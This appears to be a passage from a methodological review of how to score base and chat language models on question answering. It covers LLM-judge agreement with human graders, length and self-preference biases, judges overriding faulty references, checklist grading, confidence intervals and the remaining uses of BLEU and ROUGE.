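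Having the judge answer the question first is a poor substitute for giving it a reference answer. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) found that this improves grading when the judge's own answer is right but worsens it when that answer is wrong, because the judge then penalises correct answers that differ from its own.

### Agreement with people in recent tests

Recent LLM judges agree with people on most factual answers, but they don't all err in the same direction. In *Improving Cross-Format Robustness*, the scoring method, which includes a majority vote of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, matched human labels on about 95 percent of 200 responses.

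In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a test of answers about statutes, the automated judge and human graders agreed on 88.3 percent of answers. The judge was too strict. It rejected 15 percent of the right answers and accepted 3 percent of the wrong ones. It scored GPT-4o at 62.1 percent, while the human graders accepted 72.0 percent of the same answers.

The opposite happened in *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), a small study of an assistant that answers students' questions from policy documents. On a scale from 0 to 2, GPT-5.4 gave an average correctness score of 1.44, and people gave 1.24. Their agreement beyond chance (Cohen's kappa) was only 0.14, where 1 is perfect.

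A newer or better-known judge model isn't always better. *DocScope* (2026) compared five recent models' judgments with human labels of whether statements about long documents were factually consistent. Agreement with the human labels, measured by kappa, was 0.88 for Qwen3.6-Plus, 0.79 for GPT-5.5 and 0.78 for Claude Opus 4.7.

Other studies compare judges only with each other. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 agreed on 98.2 percent of 4,160 answers given from memory. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), all three judges agreed on 94.7 percent of 850 answers, and many of their disagreements concerned paraphrases and longer explanations. With agreement this high, the choice among these judges matters little for the score, but the judges could still be wrong because models may share the same mistakes.

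### Length, prompts and a preference for one's own answers

In *An Empirical Study of Evaluating Long-form Question Answering*, Xian, Fan and colleagues (2025) collected 5,236 long answers from seven chat models, and people rated 2,079 of them for correctness and informativeness. The questions came from ASQA, which has ambiguous factual questions; ANTIQUE, which has open-ended questions from Yahoo! Answers; and WikiEval, which has factual questions about 50 Wikipedia pages.

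The table gives rank correlations with human judgments, multiplied by 100. Each is a plain average across the seven models, recalculated because the paper's "average" rows don't match its individual figures.

| Metric | ASQA | ANTIQUE | WikiEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 18 | 6 | 57 |
| BERTScore | 20 | 2 | 56 |
| GPT-4o, general instructions | 41 | 61 | 48 |
| GPT-4o, detailed instructions | 55 | 71 | 46 |

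The judge was far better on the ambiguous and open-ended questions. On WikiEval, where a factual question has one good reference, ROUGE-L led the judge by about ten points, but with only 50 questions that lead could be chance.

ROUGE-L and BERTScore fell as answers got longer, while the LLM judges tended to err in favour of longer answers. Claude 3.5's scores rose with length on ASQA and WikiEval, and on ANTIQUE the judges' scores rose more steeply than people's did. (The paper's introduction denies that LLM judges have a length bias, but its analysis and conclusion report one.) Length alone could therefore make a base model score better than a chat model under ROUGE and worse under an LLM judge.

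Small changes in the set-up also matter. A short prompt produced more high scores than a long one, and none of nine prompts worked best for the answers of all seven models. Raising the judge's sampling temperature, which makes its output more random, did not change the ranking of ten models on ASQA, but on WikiEval, where the models' scores were close, GPT-4o moved between second and sixth place.

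A model used as a judge may also favour its own answers. Gemini 2.0's answers beat GPT-4o's 47 percent of the time when Gemini was the judge, but 26 percent when GPT-4o or Claude was. Junqueira and Moreira found no such preference in GPT-4o, which was lenient towards every model. A judge from a different developer than the models under test is still safer.

### When the judge disagrees with the reference

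A judge may also ignore the reference and rely on what it learned in training. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 judges by replacing correct references with wrong ones. The judges were still supposed to compare each answer with the reference they received, so they should have accepted answers that matched the wrong reference.

On science questions with randomly swapped reference answers, GPT-4o's accuracy as a judge fell from 98.5 to 49.8 percent, while GPT-5's fell only from 97.6 to 95.3 percent. In most errors, the judge rejected an answer that matched the false reference. The drop almost disappeared when the swapped reference matched the judge's own answer. Detailed instructions, examples and requests for step-by-step reasoning didn't solve the problem, although a Qwen3 model trained to reason did much better than its ordinary counterpart.

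*Task Matters* (2025) also found that GPT-4o relied on its own knowledge when grading. It warns that stronger models may not be safer, since GPT-5.2 was the most affected by conflicts between text and memory, though that result comes from a task that relies on memory rather than from grading.

A judge that overrides a faulty reference may correctly credit a right answer, but the score then depends on the judge's own knowledge. The tendency to override was stronger when the false reference named a famous person, so it may be weaker on obscure questions, where the judge has little knowledge to set against the reference. Evaluators can look for it by reading the cases where string matching finds the reference in the answer but the judge rejects the answer.

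### Checklists of required facts

If a full answer contains several facts, one verdict hides too much. A checklist lists the required facts and grades each one. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran (2026), in *ListQA*, apply this to 9,045 closed-book questions whose answers are lists of 3 to 10 items:

1. A program splits the model's list and the reference list into items.
2. It pairs the items one to one so that the total ROUGE-1 overlap is as high as possible.
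3. An LLM judge marks each pair as correct or incorrect, and items without a partner count as incorrect.
4. Precision is the share of the model's items that are correct, and recall is the share of the reference's items that the model got.

For example, the 2022 film *All Quiet on the Western Front* won four Academy Awards. One model named all four plus one incorrect award, for a precision of 4/5 and an F1 of 0.89. Another named all four plus three incorrect awards, for a precision of 4/7 and an F1 of 0.73. Both lists have a recall of 1, so they would score equally on recall alone.

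People checked 3,313 items from three models. The judge agreed with them on 92.8 percent and was slightly too strict. The scores were also stable. A model's average changed by at most 0.0017 across five repeated gradings, and judges with 4 to 120 billion parameters scored Claude Opus 4.6 between 0.345 and 0.362.

The method needs a complete list, and *ListQA* checks each list against a single Wikipedia table. It also gives no credit for declining to answer. For answers in prose, a checklist measures only fact recall, and someone still has to check the answer's other claims to measure fact precision.

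### A protocol for base and chat models

A fair comparison between a base model and its chat version could follow these steps:

1. Use the same questions for both models, and correct or remove faulty references first.
2. Test each model in its best format. For the base model this is usually a few examples with short answers, and for the chat model a plain question in its chat template. Choose the prompts on separate questions.
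3. Test both models again in a shared format, with the same examples and the same length limit.
4. Have people grade a random sample of each model's answers without knowing which model wrote them. The sample gives the score floor and ceiling of every metric for that model.
5. Report word precision and word recall separately, along with the median answer length, the share of answers cut off, the refusal rate, the share answered correctly and attempted precision.
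6. Give a confidence interval for each difference between the models.

*ListQA* shows why the shared format is needed. It included examples in the prompts for its base models but not for its tuned models. After tuning, F1 rose from 9.1 to 16.0 percent for Gemma 4 31B and from 8.6 to 13.4 for Qwen 3.5 35B. The prompt and the answer format changed along with the training, although Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran write that the comparison isolates the effect of training. About 14 percent of the base Gemma's replies contained no list for a program to grade, compared with 2 percent after tuning. The tuned Gemma also gave fewer than three items in 29 percent of its replies, up from 4 percent, which would tend to lower recall.

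Each model needs its own human-graded sample because a judge can be better at grading one model than another. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but the judge, Mistral Large, scored it 12.7 points lower. The gap between the judge's ceiling and floor was 0.38 for Qwen's answers and only 0.09 for Gemma's, so the judge could hardly tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates made the result worse, putting Gemma 33 points behind. A method that used human labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead at about 15 points.

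The floor-and-ceiling formula works well when the judge is reasonable. In *Beyond Case Law*, the ceiling is 0.85 and the floor is 0.03, so the formula corrects the judge's score of 62 percent to 72 percent, which matches the human score.

The correction has its own uncertainty, which *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) includes in its confidence interval. Suppose a model gets two thirds of a very large question set right, and people have graded 100 right and 100 wrong answers. By the paper's formula, the margin of error is about 8 points either way if the judge accepts 90 percent of right answers and 30 percent of wrong ones. It shrinks to about 3.5 points if the judge accepts 95 percent of right answers and 5 percent of wrong ones. On a hard question set, people should usually grade more wrong answers than right ones, because the share of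 wrong answers the judge accepts then affects the result more.

Evaluators can use the bootstrap to compute a 95 percent confidence interval for the difference between two models' scores. They draw questions at random with replacement, keeping both models' answers to each question together, and recalculate the difference. After a thousand or more repetitions, the middle 95 percent of the results form the interval. Evaluators should also redraw the human-graded samples each time.

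### One comparison, four rankings

Suppose a base model and its chat version answer the same 100 questions, each with a two-word reference answer. The base model always writes two words, and the chat model writes ten unless it declines to answer.

| What the answer contains | Base model | Chat model |
|---|---|---|
| Right, with the whole reference | 40 | 40 |
| Right, under another name | 10 | 4 |
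| Wrong, with the whole reference among several candidates | 0 | 4 |
| Wrong, with one word of the reference | 10 | 20 |
| Wrong, with no word of the reference | 40 | 12 |
| Declined | 0 | 20 |

A right answer with the whole reference has an F1 of 1 from the base model and 0.33 from the chat model. An answer with one matching word has a recall of 0.5 from either. Assuming that the judge makes no mistakes, the scores are:

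| Score | Base model | Chat model | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word precision | 0.45 | 0.11 | Which model adds fewer words that aren't in the reference? |
| Word F1 | 0.45 | 0.18 | Whose answers are closer to the reference in wording and length? |
| Word recall | 0.45 | 0.54 | Whose answers contain more of the reference's words? |
| Judge: correct, of all questions | 50% | 44% | Which model answers more questions correctly? |
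| Judge: correct, of those attempted | 50% | 55% | Whose answer is more likely to be right when it gives one? |

The base model ranks first on F1 and the judge's overall score, and the chat model ranks first on recall and attempted precision. The F1 ranking would matter to a developer whose program copies the answer into a database field. The recall ranking is weak evidence of knowledge, because the chat model's lead comes partly from 24 wrong answers that contain words from the reference. The base model suits someone who wants as many right answers as possible. The chat model suits someone for whom a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, because it gives 8 more right answers than wrong ones, while the base model gives equal numbers of each.

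A test of 100 questions would be too small to make any of this certain. Suppose only the base model is right on 18 questions and only the chat model is right on another 12. The base model leads by 6 points, with a margin of error of about 11 points either way. With 1,000 questions in the same proportions, the margin is about 3.4 points, and the lead is unlikely to be due to chance.

### Where BLEU and ROUGE remain useful

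BLEU and ROUGE are still defensible when the questions, references, prompt and answer format all stay the same. A developer who retrains a model every week could run ROUGE-L each time with very little compute. If the score falls from 0.62 to 0.41, that is a good reason to read the answers, but the drop doesn't show how many are wrong. The developer should report the median answer length with the score, because a change in length can move the score even when the model's knowledge hasn't changed.

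ROUGE also works fairly well on short items in a fixed format, such as names, dates and titles, because they leave little room for paraphrase. In *ListQA*, accepting every pair with a ROUGE-1 of at least 0.5 matched human judgments on 89.3 percent of items, only 3.5 points below the LLM judge. When ROUGE was used to pair items for the judge, the pairings were correct 99.7 percent of the time.

These scores are also worth reporting because they allow comparison with older results. *Towards Robust Evaluation* (Srivastava and Memon, 2024) lists ROUGE-L and BLEU-1 as the metrics for MS MARCO, whose reference answers people wrote in their own words, and three versions of ROUGE for ELI5. A new paper can report the same metric next to a judge's score, along with the software, its settings and the number of references. It should leave out BLEU-4 if the references are only a few words long.
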